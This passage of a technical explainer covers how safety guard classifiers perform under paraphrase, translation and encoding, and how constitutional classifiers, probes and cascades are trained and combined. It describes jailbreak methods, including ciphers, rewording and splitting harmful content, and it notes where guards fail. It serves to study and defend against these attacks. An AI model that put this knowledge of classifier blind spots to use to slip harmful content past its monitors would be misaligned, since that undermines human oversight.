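| Llama Guard 3 1B | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.80% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.49% |

Flips in the confidently unsafe band are the most worrying. For half of the replies that Llama Guard 3 8B had confidently classified as unsafe, at least one paraphrase changed the verdict to "safe". Larger models were not reliably more consistent. IBM's larger Granite Guardian flipped more often in this band than the smaller one.

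Pinneri and Louizos do not report how many replies each band held, but the percentages imply minimum counts. Granite Guardian 8B's 0.06% flip rate in the safe band requires more than 1,500 replies, while its 60% rate in the unsafe band could come from as few as five. For Llama Guard 3 8B, they also report that 59.09% of all replies with scores below 0.5 flipped, which requires at least 22 replies. If there were exactly 22, then 13 flipped, and a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 39% to 77%. The high rates are good evidence that unsafe verdicts are fragile, but they may be too imprecise to rank the six models.

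The number of paraphrases per reply is also missing, although trying more paraphrases raises the label flip rate. If the paraphrases were independent and equally likely to flip the label, a 50% flip rate would mean that each had a 21% chance of doing so with three paraphrases per reply, but only a 7% chance with ten.

Some flips may have corrected a wrong verdict. The test uses no human labels for the replies, and the guards seem to have scored most of them as safe, so some of the few "unsafe" verdicts were probably false alarms. Other flips may reflect a change in meaning, because the model that filtered the paraphrases was often wrong about which sentences were equivalent.

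A smaller test avoids the second problem. Pinneri and Louizos wrote and checked 15 to 18 paraphrases each of a polite refusal and a statement of agreement, then scored them as replies to many prompts. For Llama Guard 3 8B, the refusal "Hmm, let's talk about something else!" had an average safety score of 0.976. But with at least one prompt, it scored 0.99 lower than the original refusal, even though it is harmless whatever the user asked. Guard models are usually instructed to judge only the reply, but here the combination of prompt and wording could determine the verdict.

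### Training on sets of paraphrases

Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guards to give similar scores to all the paraphrases in a set. For each set, they calculated one target score *p̂* from the guard's own scores *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ. They then minimised the average distance from the target, known as an L1 loss:

*L* = (1/*n*) (|*p*₁ − *p̂*| + |*p*₂ − *p̂*| + … + |*p*ₙ − *p̂*|).

This is called consistency training. It needs no human labels, because the guard learns from its own scores. The researchers trained only a small set of added parameters and left the original model fixed.

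When a guard is trained to give paraphrases the same score, its verdict depends heavily on the target score. Suppose the bakery's assistant reveals part of the recipe, and a guard gives five paraphrases of its reply safety scores of 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.90 and 0.95. The mean is 0.52, just above the 0.5 cutoff for "safe". Training towards the mean would lead the guard to call all five paraphrases safe, although it had originally called three of them unsafe.

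This helps explain why averaging caused a drift towards "safe" in the experiment. For some models, no replies remained in the confidently unsafe band. On BeaverTails, a benchmark with human labels, accuracy fell by an average of 0.7% for the larger models and 1.3% for the smaller ones. Using the median also lowered accuracy.

The researchers' alternative, which they call a skew-aware target, takes the shape of the scores into account:

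1. Convert each score to log-odds, *z* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which spreads out scores close to 0 and 1.
2. Find the quartiles *Q*₁, *Q*₂ and *Q*₃ of the converted scores and calculate the skewness, (*Q*₁ + *Q*₃ − 2*Q*₂)/(*Q*₃ − *Q*₁).
3. If the skewness is clearly positive, a few paraphrases look much safer than the rest, so set the target low, for instance at the 25th percentile. If it is clearly negative, set it high, for instance at the 75th. Otherwise, set it slightly below the middle, at about the 40th.

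In the bakery's case, the skewness is about 0.85, and the target is 0.25. Training therefore pulls the two high scores down towards "unsafe".

The same rule can also raise unsafe scores. If the five scores were 0.05, 0.10, 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80, the skewness would be negative and the target would be 0.75. That target is sensible if the two low scores are mistakes. But if those two paraphrases revealed an ingredient that the other three left out, the guard would learn to overlook it, because consistency training moves scores toward the prevailing ones in the set whether or not those are correct.

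### Did training reduce the flips?

With the skew-aware target, the average flip rate for Llama Guard 3 8B fell from 44.5% to a reported 24.7%, although the trained model's three published band rates average 27.8%. Across all six models, the average fell from 36.1% to 14.9%. Accuracy on BeaverTails improved for five of the six, including Llama Guard 3 8B, which rose from 72.5% to 74.5%. These gains suggest the method did more than push every score in one direction.

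The averages are harder to interpret because they weight the three bands equally, whatever their size. Suppose Llama Guard 3 8B had originally scored 22 replies below 0.5 and 1,500 above. At the paper's flip rates of 59.09% below 0.5 and 0.54% above, only about 1.4% of all replies would have flipped, even though the average of the bands was 44.5%.

Training also moves replies between bands, which alone can change the flip rates. Pinneri and Louizos show this with temperature scaling, which divides every log-odds value by the same number. This never moves a score across 0.5, so it cannot change a verdict. It still cut ShieldGemma 9B's average flip rate from 29.8% to 1.1% by changing which replies counted as ambiguous or confident.

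The flip rates on each side of a score of 0.5 are a better guide. Among replies that the guards scored as unsafe (below 0.5), consistency training lowered the flip rate for all six models, though the drop for Llama Guard 3 8B was modest, from 59.1% to 50.0%. Among replies scored as safe, the rate rose for five of the six, including Llama Guard 3 8B, where it went from 0.54% to 1.59%. That model's overall flip rate after training is therefore at least 1.59%, which is higher than before training if it originally scored fewer than about 1.8% of the replies as unsafe.

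Training made flips from "unsafe" to "safe" less frequent among the replies where they could occur, but it also led to more flips from "safe" to "unsafe". Whether this trade-off is bad depends on whether the developer cares more about missed harm or false positives.

It also had mixed effects on calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Llama Guard 3 8B's calibration error fell from 0.256 to 0.183, but Granite Guardian 2B's nearly doubled, from 0.047 to 0.089.

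### Styles that were not in training

A guard might learn to recognise the kinds of paraphrase in its training set without becoming more consistent in general. To check for this, Pinneri and Louizos tested the models on replies rewritten in four styles not used in training: Shakespeare, legal documents, melodrama and pirate talk. The table gives the label flip rates before and after training.

| Guard model | Confidently unsafe | Ambiguous | Confidently safe |
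|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 58.3% → 37.0% | 84.2% → 74.6% | 6.5% → 10.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 84.9% → 27.3% | 91.3% → 82.3% | 13.3% → 17.0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 20.0% → 16.7% | 68.9% → 72.0% | 18.9% → 26.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 27.3% → 16.7% | 88.1% → 78.4% | 49.4% → 30.3% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 42.3% → 18.2% | 84.4% → 56.0% | 9.7% → 4.0% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 54.6% → 25.0% | 90.7% → 56.3% | 11.5% → 10.2% |

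Pinneri and Louizos conclude that the gains generalise to new styles. This is true for the unsafe band, where the rate fell for all six models, and for most of the ambiguous band, but in the safe band the rate rose for three of the six.

Before training, Granite Guardian 8B changed its verdict on 0.06% of the replies it had confidently judged safe when they were reworded with ordinary paraphrases, and on 18.9% when they were reworded in the four unusual styles. A developer who tested only ordinary paraphrases would have concluded that the guard was almost perfectly stable on safe replies.

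### Commercial services under small edits

Businesses often use a moderation service whose model they cannot inspect or retrain. In *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, Achara and Chhabra (2025) tested four of these: OpenAI's moderation service, Google's Perspective API and Cloud Natural Language, and a service from Clarifai. They changed online comments either by using software to translate a single sentence into German and back, or by having GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite the comment.

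They then compared the share of comments that each service flagged before and after rewording. For OpenAI's service, back-translation changed this share by about 5 to 6 percentage points, depending on the dataset, and rewriting changed it by 20 to 32. Rewriting changed Clarifai's share the least, by 5 to 13 points.

These figures measure the overall share of comments flagged, not the label flip rate, so they can hide flips. If 30 comments in 100 lose their flag and 25 others gain one, the share changes by only 5 points although 55 verdicts have changed. The paper also gives some results for flagged comments alone. After GPT-3.5 rewrote the Reddit comments that OpenAI's service had flagged, the service still flagged only 35% of them.

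Achara and Chhabra read 100 harmful Reddit comments after rewriting and judged that 16 had become harmless. In a sample of 200 from the other datasets, 19 had become harmless. These shares are much too small to explain a 65% loss of flags, but GPT-3.5 was told only to rewrite each comment, and it often replaced insults with milder words. Politeness is relevant to the verdict when a policy forbids rudeness, but it should make no difference when the policy forbids instructions for making a weapon, so a test on insults is weak evidence of how the classifier would handle rewordings of those instructions.

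Classifiers also differ widely on harmless prompts. In *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests*, Punjabi tested five classifiers on paraphrases of 150 harmless prompts, drawn from two collections of prompts designed to look harmful. At their default thresholds, the classifiers rejected between 5% and 92% of the paraphrases. Punjabi also ranked each original prompt among its paraphrases by score. If a classifier treated originals and paraphrases alike, every rank would be equally likely, but for all five classifiers some ranks came up far more often than others. One possible reason is that the original wordings were chosen because they sound alarming, and paraphrasing made them sound less so.

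Punjabi's remedy is to set a separate threshold for each prompt, using the scores of its paraphrases. This reduced the false positive rates to 11–23%, but it also reduced detection of harmful prompts on another benchmark from 36–100% to 10–42%.

### Results across languages

To test whether a guard model is invariant to translation, evaluators need to run it on the same texts in several languages and compare its verdicts on each text. Most multilingual benchmarks instead report an F1 score for each language. A large gap between languages is a warning sign, but equal scores do not establish invariance, because the model may misjudge different texts in each language.

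The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* reports results on RTP-LX, a multilingual collection of toxic prompts. The last column averages the results for 30 languages beyond the ten or so most widely used ones.

| Guard model | English | Arabic | 30 other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0 | 46.6 | 46.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 37.6 | 44.4 | 42.7 |
| WildGuard 7B | 93.9 | 17.3 | 37.5 |
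| PolyGuard-Qwen 7B | 91.2 | 84.9 | 78.6 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 92.1 | 88.4 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | 74.8 | 43.5 | 43.9 |

WildGuard performs very well in English but is nearly useless in Arabic. Llama Guard 3 has a much smaller gap between the two languages, but only because it also scores poorly in English. PolyGuard was built to close this gap and does well in both. *PolyGuard* (2025) describes a training set of 1.91 million examples in 17 languages and a benchmark of 29,000 examples that combines real conversations with human-checked machine translations. The model beat earlier classifiers by 5.5% on several benchmarks.

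The two rows for Qwen3Guard differ only in how they count controversial texts, yet loose mode scores 17 points lower than strict mode in English and 45 lower in Arabic. The guard apparently labels many toxic prompts "controversial", and does so more often outside English. *SingGuard* (2026), which introduces another multilingual guard, reports that Qwen3Guard 8B in loose mode scores 84 on PolyGuard's benchmark but 52 on RTP-LX. In strict mode the same model averages 85 on RTP-LX, so most of that gap comes from how loose mode counts controversial texts.

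*SingGuard* also observes that guards tend to miss unsafe prompts in languages other than English, though the prompts they do flag are usually unsafe, so their overall accuracy can look respectable even when they catch few harmful texts. The paper's own 8-billion-parameter model scores 89 on both benchmarks combined.

Guards that do well on standard test sets can fail on the way people write in a particular place. *Lost in Localization* (2025) tested 13 safety systems on Singlish, the English-based vernacular of Singapore, and on Chinese, Malay and Tamil. WildGuard, which had averaged 86 on English benchmarks, scored 47. Amazon's Bedrock guardrail scored 66.5 in Singlish but 0.6 in both Chinese and Tamil, so it missed almost everything harmful in those two languages. Qwen3Guard 8B and gpt-oss-safeguard scored highest, at 82 each, which suggests that newer guards have closed much of the gap.

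Users also switch languages within a sentence. *MrGuard* (2025) compared guards on English prompts and on versions that mix several languages. The F1 score of one guard, DUO-Guard, fell from 90.6 on the English prompts to 71.2 on the mixed versions.

Measuring this is difficult partly because of the quality of the test data. Machine translation is inexpensive, but it may produce sentences that no native speaker would write, and a guard trained on similar translations may classify them more accurately than real text. *PL-Guard* (2025) offers a manually annotated benchmark for Polish, which is not one of Llama Guard's eight languages. *BabelSafe* (2026) builds its tests from regional AI regulations in their original languages. If the rules differ between two regions, a guard that applies them correctly may need to give a text and its faithful translation different verdicts.

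## How constitutional classifiers are trained on paraphrased and encoded text

Pinneri and Louizos took existing guard models and trained them further to give paraphrases similar scores. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers depend more on the variety of their training examples, which a language model writes from a constitution. Sharma and colleagues published this method in 2025 but withheld some details for security reasons.

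Anthropic still uses constitutional classifiers. In August 2026, it reported that it had consulted experts and rewritten the constitution of Claude Fable 5's biology classifier to describe harmless uses in more detail.

### What a constitution contains

The constitution that Sharma and colleagues published covers chemical weapons. Its first half lists what to block: acquiring, making, preparing or delivering any chemical on Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, and getting around the controls on buying such chemicals. The second half lists what to allow: ordinary chemistry, such as the chemistry of baking; everyday tasks outside chemistry, such as making a sandwich; and harmful activity outside chemistry, such as running a Ponzi scheme.

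Including fraud in the list of harmless content trains the classifier to apply one policy rather than react to anything that sounds criminal. Fraud such as Ponzi schemes has to be handled by the main model's own training.

Several of the harmless entries reuse words from the forbidden list. One is about release systems for a computer program, and another about increasing concentration while working. Like the contrasting templates that OpenAI's team used, these entries probably help stop the classifier from relying on single words.

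The harmless half of the constitution also helps the classifier catch harmful text. Sharma and colleagues found that adding training examples generated from it improved robustness by over 40%, although the training set already contained a fixed pool of harmless text. They suggest that these examples help the classifier recognise the kind of harmless text the researchers used to set its threshold.

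In the bakery's case, the question about nuts scored 0.55 and the request for a shopping list scored 0.45, so any threshold low enough to block the request would also block the question. If more harmless examples lower the question's score to 0.20, the bakery can set the threshold at 0.40, which blocks the request and allows the question, even though the request still scores 0.45.

### From rules to training examples

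A language model expanded the entries in the constitution into topics and subtopics, then wrote prompts and replies about each. To get harmful examples, the team used "helpful-only" models, which Anthropic trains to answer every request. Even these models sometimes refused or went off topic, so the team filtered out such replies to keep the classifier from learning from refusals labelled as harmful.

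The team then made transformed copies of both harmful and harmless examples, using translations, paraphrases, ciphers and the styles of known attacks. For the bakery, a request for the recipe might become a Polish translation and a formal letter, both labelled "block". A question about opening hours would go through the same changes and keep the label "allow". If the bakery translated only the forbidden requests, the classifier could learn to treat Polish itself as a sign of harm.

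To reduce false positives, the developers also added a fixed set of harmless prompts that, according to Anthropic, came from a contractor. For an early prototype, they added attacks generated by a language model and about as many harmless questions on the same subjects. Sharma and colleagues left these attacks and questions out of their improved system because the harmless questions were so close to the forbidden content that they made the training data noisy.

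The classifiers worked best when the team started from a language model trained only to predict text. A model already trained to refuse harmful requests may classify by a different standard of harm than the constitution's. For instance, it might classify every discussion of explosives as harmful, although this constitution covers only chemical weapons.

Copying a label from an original text to its transformed version assumes that the transformation preserves meaning. Sharma and colleagues checked this for their test prompts by giving both versions to a helpful-only model and comparing its answers. They discarded the transformed prompt if the answers did not overlap enough, so the model's answers determined whether the meaning counted as preserved.

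However, the result depends on which model has to decode the prompts. The team used a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the test would have excluded prompts in codes too difficult for that model. A more capable model might decode and answer those prompts, so developers need to rebuild the test set as models improve.

### Blocking codes without reading them

The input classifier works much like a guard model. The developers place the conversation inside fixed instructions, and the model completes a sentence stating whether the conversation is harmful. Under these instructions, a conversation is harmful if it requests or provides help with chemical weapons, or if the user tries to teach the assistant a cipher, a new language or another form of encryption, whatever the coded text contains. The model should also flag any conversation that is completely unintelligible to it.

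The training data can reinforce this rule. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues describe an early version of the data in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. It was generated from a constitution that listed teaching the model new ciphers as restricted content.

This rule deliberately gives up exact invariance. If a child teaches the bakery's assistant a secret code and uses it to ask when the shop opens, the classifier blocks a question that it would allow in plain English. What the developers want here is a one-sided property:

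if *f*(*x*) = block, then *f*(*t*(*x*)) = block.

The classifier should block forbidden requests even when they are encoded, but it may also block encoded requests that would be allowed in plain text. It can therefore work without decoding anything, which avoids part of the problem that Shannon's ciphers pose. The drawback is that it may block people who use codes for harmless reasons.

The rule does not cover codes that people agreed on elsewhere, or the many standard encodings that the assistant can already decode. For standard encodings, the classifier has to recognise the encoding as suspicious or work out what the text means. It may learn to do this from encoded training examples.

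The rule also makes test results harder to interpret. If a classifier blocks an encoded request for a weapon, it may be responding to the request or only to the encoding. A tester can find out which by encoding harmless requests in the same way. If the classifier blocks those too, it is responding to the encoding, and its high detection rate doesn't show that it can identify harmful content in encoded text.

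### Scoring a reply one token at a time

The output classifier has a harder task than the input classifier because it must judge a reply that the main model is still writing. A small extra layer turns the classifier's internal state after each token into a score between 0 and 1. Sharma and colleagues found that both classifiers performed better when they completed a sentence, as the input classifier does, but they used the extra layer for replies because it made continuous scoring simpler.

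If *s*ₖ is the score after the *k*th token, the system stops the reply at the first token for which *s*ₖ ≥ τ, the threshold. The table shows scores for an imaginary reply from the bakery's assistant, with τ = 0.80 and one score per phrase instead of one per token.

| Next phrase in the reply | Score | Highest score so far |
|---|---|---|
| "Thanks for asking!" | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| "We bake every morning." | 0.05 | 0.05 |
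| "To make our biscuits at home," | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| "melt 200 grams of black treacle" | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| "and enjoy them with tea." | 0.30 | 0.85 |

In actual use, the system stops the reply at the fourth phrase, so the low score for the fifth phrase is irrelevant because the main model would never write that phrase.

For training, each reply has just one label, *y*, which is 1 if the complete reply is harmful and 0 if it is not. The classifier makes a prediction *p*ₖ at every token, and a standard penalty called binary cross-entropy measures how far that prediction is from the label:

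ℓₖ = −[*y* ln *p*ₖ + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*ₖ)].

A confident wrong prediction gets a much larger penalty than an uncertain one. The simplest choice is to set *p*ₖ to the current score *s*ₖ. The reply in the table is harmful, but its score has fallen to 0.30 at the fifth phrase, so the penalty there is −ln 0.30, or about 1.20. That penalty is pointless because the system has already stopped the reply.

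The developers can instead let *p*ₖ be the highest score so far (the cumulative maximum). The penalty for the fifth phrase is then −ln 0.85, or about 0.16. If a harmless reply had received the same scores, the high score on its fourth phrase would make the penalty about 1.90 for that phrase and every later one. This matches how the system works, because a single high score is enough to cut off a harmless reply.

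However, the cumulative maximum makes training less stable. At each position, only the highest-scoring token so far affects how the model's parameters change. Sharma and colleagues therefore moved gradually from one choice to the other:

*p*ₖ = (1 − ω)*s*ₖ + ω max(*s*₁, …, *s*ₖ).

The weight ω starts at 0 and reaches 1 three-quarters of the way through training.

A classifier can detect a harmful reply but stop it too late. To check for this, the researchers collected 10,000 full replies to jailbreak attempts. The system blocked 96.70% of the attempts. Where only the output classifier had responded, the researchers cut the reply at the token where the score first crossed the threshold and used a language model to check whether the visible part was already harmful. They found 117 such cases. In total, the system missed about 4.5% of the attempts or stopped them too late.

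The software around the classifier also has to work correctly. During human testing, a bug let some people see up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply.

### Tests on transformations left out of training

To test their improved system, Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned Claude 3.5 Haiku into input and output classifiers and used them to guard the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They made test prompts by combining ten questions about chemical weapons with published attack techniques, techniques from internal testing, and transformations such as ciphers, translations and rewordings. They kept only prompts that got a harmful answer from a helpful-only model.

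Some of these transformations also appeared in the training data, so the team built a separate set of 5,681 attempts using only techniques and transformations absent from that data. Before grading, a language model turned any encoded replies into plain English. An attempt counted as successful if the reply covered at least two harmful topics and at least a quarter of those that a helpful-only model usually covered. The success rate was 86% against Claude with only its own safety training and under 5% with the classifiers added.

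The paper's chart labels these as results on held-out jailbreaks, but in its announcement Anthropic reports the fall from 86% to 4.4% as measured on 10,000 generated prompts. The difference matters because a set that includes transformations seen in training is a weaker test of generalisation than a held-out set.

If the 4.4% describes all 10,000 prompts, about 440 attempts succeeded. If those prompts included the 5,681 held-out attempts, at most 7.7% of the held-out attempts succeeded, even if they account for all 440 successes. So on either reading of the 4.4%, the classifiers stopped most attacks in unfamiliar forms.

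The test is still easier than it may look, because Sharma and colleagues chose the classifiers' thresholds to catch as many attempts as possible in their own jailbreak data, within limits on false positives. Tuning two thresholds is unlikely to overfit a large test set, but a fresh set would have provided better evidence.

The thousands of attempts also came from only ten questions. If one question is unusually easy for the classifiers to recognise, they may catch hundreds of its variants for the same reason. A measured success rate of 5% across 5,681 independent attempts would have a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points. Variants of the same question are not independent, so the real uncertainty is larger.

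The success rate also measures the whole system, not just how often a disguise changes a classifier's label. An attempt can fail because a classifier blocks it, because Claude refuses, or because the disguise confuses Claude too much to give a useful answer.

The output classifier did better on the held-out set than on the full one. Sharma and colleagues give two likely reasons. First, they chose the held-out attempts by how the prompts were transformed, and an unfamiliar prompt can still lead to a reply in a familiar form. Second, some of the unfamiliar attacks made the main model write worse replies, which may have looked more suspicious. The held-out set is therefore a reasonable test of whether the input classifier generalises to new transformations, but a poor test for the output classifier.

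### More transformations, more data and larger models

In the same paper, Sharma and colleagues compared their classifiers with Claude 3.5 Sonnet prompted to act as a classifier in three ways: with written instructions alone, with instructions and step-by-step reasoning, and with 32 examples from the training data. The trained classifiers stopped more attacks than all three, although they came from the smaller Haiku model. This is some evidence that the robustness comes from training on a large, varied dataset, which written instructions and a few examples evidently did not match.

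The researchers then changed one part of the training setup at a time and measured the share of attacks the classifiers caught at fixed limits on false positives. They trained input classifiers with 1 to 66 transformations and output classifiers with 0 to 11. Detection generally rose with more transformations. All the classifiers in this experiment used a quarter of the usual amount of training data, so the gain appears to come from greater variety and not simply from more text.

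Detection also improved with more training data and larger classifiers. Among input classifiers, larger models had a smaller gap between the full test set and the held-out set. This suggests that part of their invariance comes from what the underlying language model learned before it was trained to recognise harm.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a large language model as a classifier, using about 70,000 prompts, half of them seeking information about biological weapons. On the main test, which contained unseen transformations and attacks by human testers, it did as well as some fully retrained models, although those models fit data like its training set better. The researchers suggest that the larger underlying model helped it generalise.

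These results are an average over attacks that the researchers could think of, so they do not show that enough transformations would eventually cover every attack. Training on the 66 known transformations is likely to help against a new cipher that resembles one of them, but a new cipher may hide the text in a way that none of them does. The experiments do not show how likely this is, because there is no list of all possible disguises from which to draw a random sample.

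### Reading the prompt and reply together

Later testing found weaknesses in the 2025 design when attackers split harmful content into harmless-looking pieces or made replies look innocent without their prompts.

Such disguises often make the main model less capable too. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that some of them reduced a model's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science questions, from 74% to as low as 32%. The loss varied widely between attacks, and Anthropic concludes that attackers can probably find disguises that preserve more of the model's ability.

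Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, which scores each token of a reply in the context of the whole conversation. This change more than halved the rate at which human red teamers found serious vulnerabilities.

The change increased the classifiers' computation by half, and the 2025 system already required a lot. In a sample of 1,000 exchanges from Claude.ai, Sharma and colleagues found an average of about 19,300 tokens in the input and 600 in the reply. Because input made up about 97% of the text to be classified, a system can save the most computation by processing prompts more efficiently.

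### Checking most conversations cheaply

Most conversations are clearly harmless, so Cunningham and colleagues added a cheaper first check. In their two-stage cascade, a small classifier screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier, which decides whether to block them. The first classifier can afford many false alarms, because a false alarm only leads to a second check. The average cost is

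*C* = *C*₁ + *qC*₂,

where *C*₁ and *C*₂ are the costs of the two classifiers and *q* is the share of traffic that reaches the second. In the first version, *q* was about 10%.

To save compute, the larger second classifier checks only the exchanges that the small first one flags, so the cascade misses any reworded attack that the first one misses, even if the second would have caught it. If the first classifier catches 98% of attacks and the second catches 98% of those it receives, the cascade catches 0.98 × 0.98, or about 96%. A perfect second classifier would raise that figure only to 98%.

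Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that a cascade of two classifiers could score slightly better than its stronger classifier alone. The two classifiers made different mistakes, so the first let through some harmless texts that the second would have blocked. The researchers caution that this gain, measured on a fixed set of attacks, may disappear when attackers look for texts that reliably get past the first classifier.

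### Using the guarded model's own activations

Running even a small language model over every conversation takes a lot of compute. But the main model already processes the same text, producing long lists of numbers, called activations, for each token at each layer. A classifier can use these activations instead of processing the text from scratch.

The simplest such classifier is a linear probe. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

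*z*ₖ = *w* · *h*ₖ + *b*.

Here *h*ₖ contains the activations at token *k*, and training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. *z*ₖ is the log-odds that the exchange is harmful. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each, computing *z*ₖ takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion, more than 20,000 times as many.

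Probes may have a particular advantage with encoded text. To answer an encoded request, the main model has to work out at least part of what it means, and its activations may reflect that meaning. A separate classifier, which is usually a smaller model, has to decode the text itself.

Anthropic's publications differ in emphasis on how hard it is to fool a probe. Anthropic argues that manipulating a model's internal representations is much harder than manipulating its final answer. In the earlier study, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warned that probes might do worse under direct attack, partly because they are built into the model being attacked. They tested the probes on attacks from people trying to defeat other classifiers. Red teamers later attacked the complete 2026 system directly, but it combined a probe with a separate classifier, so the results do not establish how robust a probe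 is by itself.

### Training the probe

A long prompt can contain one harmful passage among thousands of harmless words. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that a probe averaging over the whole prompt did worse than the smallest language model they tested, apparently because the harmless text diluted the harmful passage's effect on the average. They got better results by computing a running average that gives recent tokens more weight and taking its highest value anywhere in the prompt.

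Cunningham and colleagues also smoothed the 2026 probe's output during training by averaging the log-odds over the latest 16 tokens to get *z̄*ₖ. A single odd token then has little effect on the average, while a harmful passage keeps it high. The probe performed worse when they averaged over many more tokens or did not average at all.

They also changed the penalty to deal with a problem in the training labels. Suppose two replies both begin "Our ginger biscuits contain". One continues with "no nuts" and the other gives the recipe. If such replies are equally common, ordinary cross-entropy pushes the score for the shared opening towards 0.5, though the opening is harmless in both cases. To avoid this, the researchers multiplied the penalty at each token by a weight:

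*L* = Σ *w*ₖℓₖ, with *w*ₖ = exp(*z̄*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z̄*ⱼ).

The weights *w*ₖ apply to tokens and are separate from the probe's weights *w*. The penalty gives the most weight to tokens where the probe assigns the highest probability of harm. If the smoothed log-odds at four points in a reply are −4, −3, 0 and 2, the weights are about 0.2%, 0.6%, 11.8% and 87.4%. When the reply is harmful, the low scores for its harmless opening add almost nothing to the penalty. When the reply is harmless, the high score at the end gets most of the weight, so training heavily penalizes the kind of error that would have cut off the reply.

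Both changes reduced the attack success rate, and together they worked better than either alone. They also outperformed the cumulative maximum and the gradual transition that Sharma and colleagues used. That comparison covered only probes, so it does not show that the new penalty would also improve the fully fine-tuned classifiers of 2025.

The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from human red teamers whose work was not in the training data. The probe used activations from every layer and let about 1.4% of the attacks succeed. It did better than a very small separate classifier and almost as well as one made from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific questions. Because the attacks were recordings, nobody could adapt them to the probe.

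### Combining the probe with a classifier

When Cunningham and colleagues averaged the log-odds from the probe and the separate Haiku classifier, fewer attacks succeeded than with either alone or with two separate classifiers together. The probe and the Haiku classifier ranked attacks less similarly than the two separate classifiers did. Defence-in-depth depends on such differences, which appeared here even though all three were trained on the same kind of data.

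The researchers chose the best weighting for each pair using the test set, which can make a combination look better than it is. But equal weights worked almost as well when combining the probe with the Haiku classifier, so this choice probably explains little of the gain.

The final system, designed for Claude Sonnet 4.5, uses the probe to screen every exchange. If the probe's score passes a threshold, the Haiku classifier examines the exchange too, and the system combines their log-odds:

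*z*final = 0.55 *z*probe + 0.45 *z*classifier.

Suppose the probe gives an exchange log-odds of 1 and the classifier gives −3. The weighted sum is −0.80, or about a 31% probability of harm, because the classifier's strongly negative score outweighs the probe's mildly positive one. If the classifier had given −1, the sum would have been 0.10, or about 52%. The weighted sum therefore reflects the strength of both scores, whereas a simple cascade would leave the decision to the second classifier.

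Over a month of traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage. The table shows how much computation each design uses relative to the 2025 design.

| Design | How it checks an exchange | Relative compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | Separate classifiers for prompt and reply | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | One classifier reads both together | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | A small classifier screens everything, and a larger one checks suspicious exchanges | 27.8 |
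| Final system | A probe screens everything, and a classifier helps judge suspicious exchanges | 3.5 |

Cunningham and colleagues say the final system uses about 40 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. It uses about 29 times less than the 2025 design. They presented the work at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026, and the published abstract has the same headline figures.

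Anthropic also reports that the 2025 classifiers added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model they guarded, and that the new system would add about 1% for Claude Opus 4.0's traffic. The two percentages refer to different guarded models, so their ratio is only a rough measure of the improvement.

### Asking the model to assess its own conversation

In a more recent method, the main model itself does the classifying. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) follow each of Claude's replies with a short instruction to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude then states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involves, and how urgently a person should review it. This takes little extra compute because the system reuses the computation Claude has already done on the conversation.

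Like a probe, self-assessment uses the same model that had to understand the request to answer it. If a new version of Claude can decode harder ciphers, that version also assesses the conversations that use them. Because the assessment comes after the reply, it cannot stop that reply, but it helps Anthropic find misuse and improve its other classifiers.

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with another model, so a disguised harmful conversation that neither flags does not count as a miss. Zhang and colleagues also report that since June 2026 self-assessment has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified.

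## The cost in refused harmless requests

A classifier that can catch a forbidden request in Polish or Morse code also has to judge all the other messages written that way, and most of them are harmless. People ask about opening hours in Polish, teachers set cipher puzzles, and programmers paste encoded data into chatbots. Each language or encoding that developers want the classifier to handle adds another group of harmless texts that it can wrongly flag.

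Suppose the bakery's system reads each message in 20 ways, such as plain English, a translation and several codes, and blocks it if any reading looks like a request for the recipe. If each reading of a harmless message has an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the message has a 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%, chance of being blocked. A learned classifier has a similar problem, although it doesn't run 20 separate checks. If disguised requests get lower scores than plain ones, the developers have to lower the threshold to catch them. The lower threshold applies to every message, so the classifier also blocks more harmless ones.

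Harmless science also resembles harmful science in content, so even a classifier unaffected by wording would still have trouble telling them apart. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists make by growing the pathogen they want to protect against. Scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom to develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure.

Developers can respond by setting the classifier to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that only requests that look very clearly safe get through. Anthropic calls this a safety margin. A wider margin catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones.

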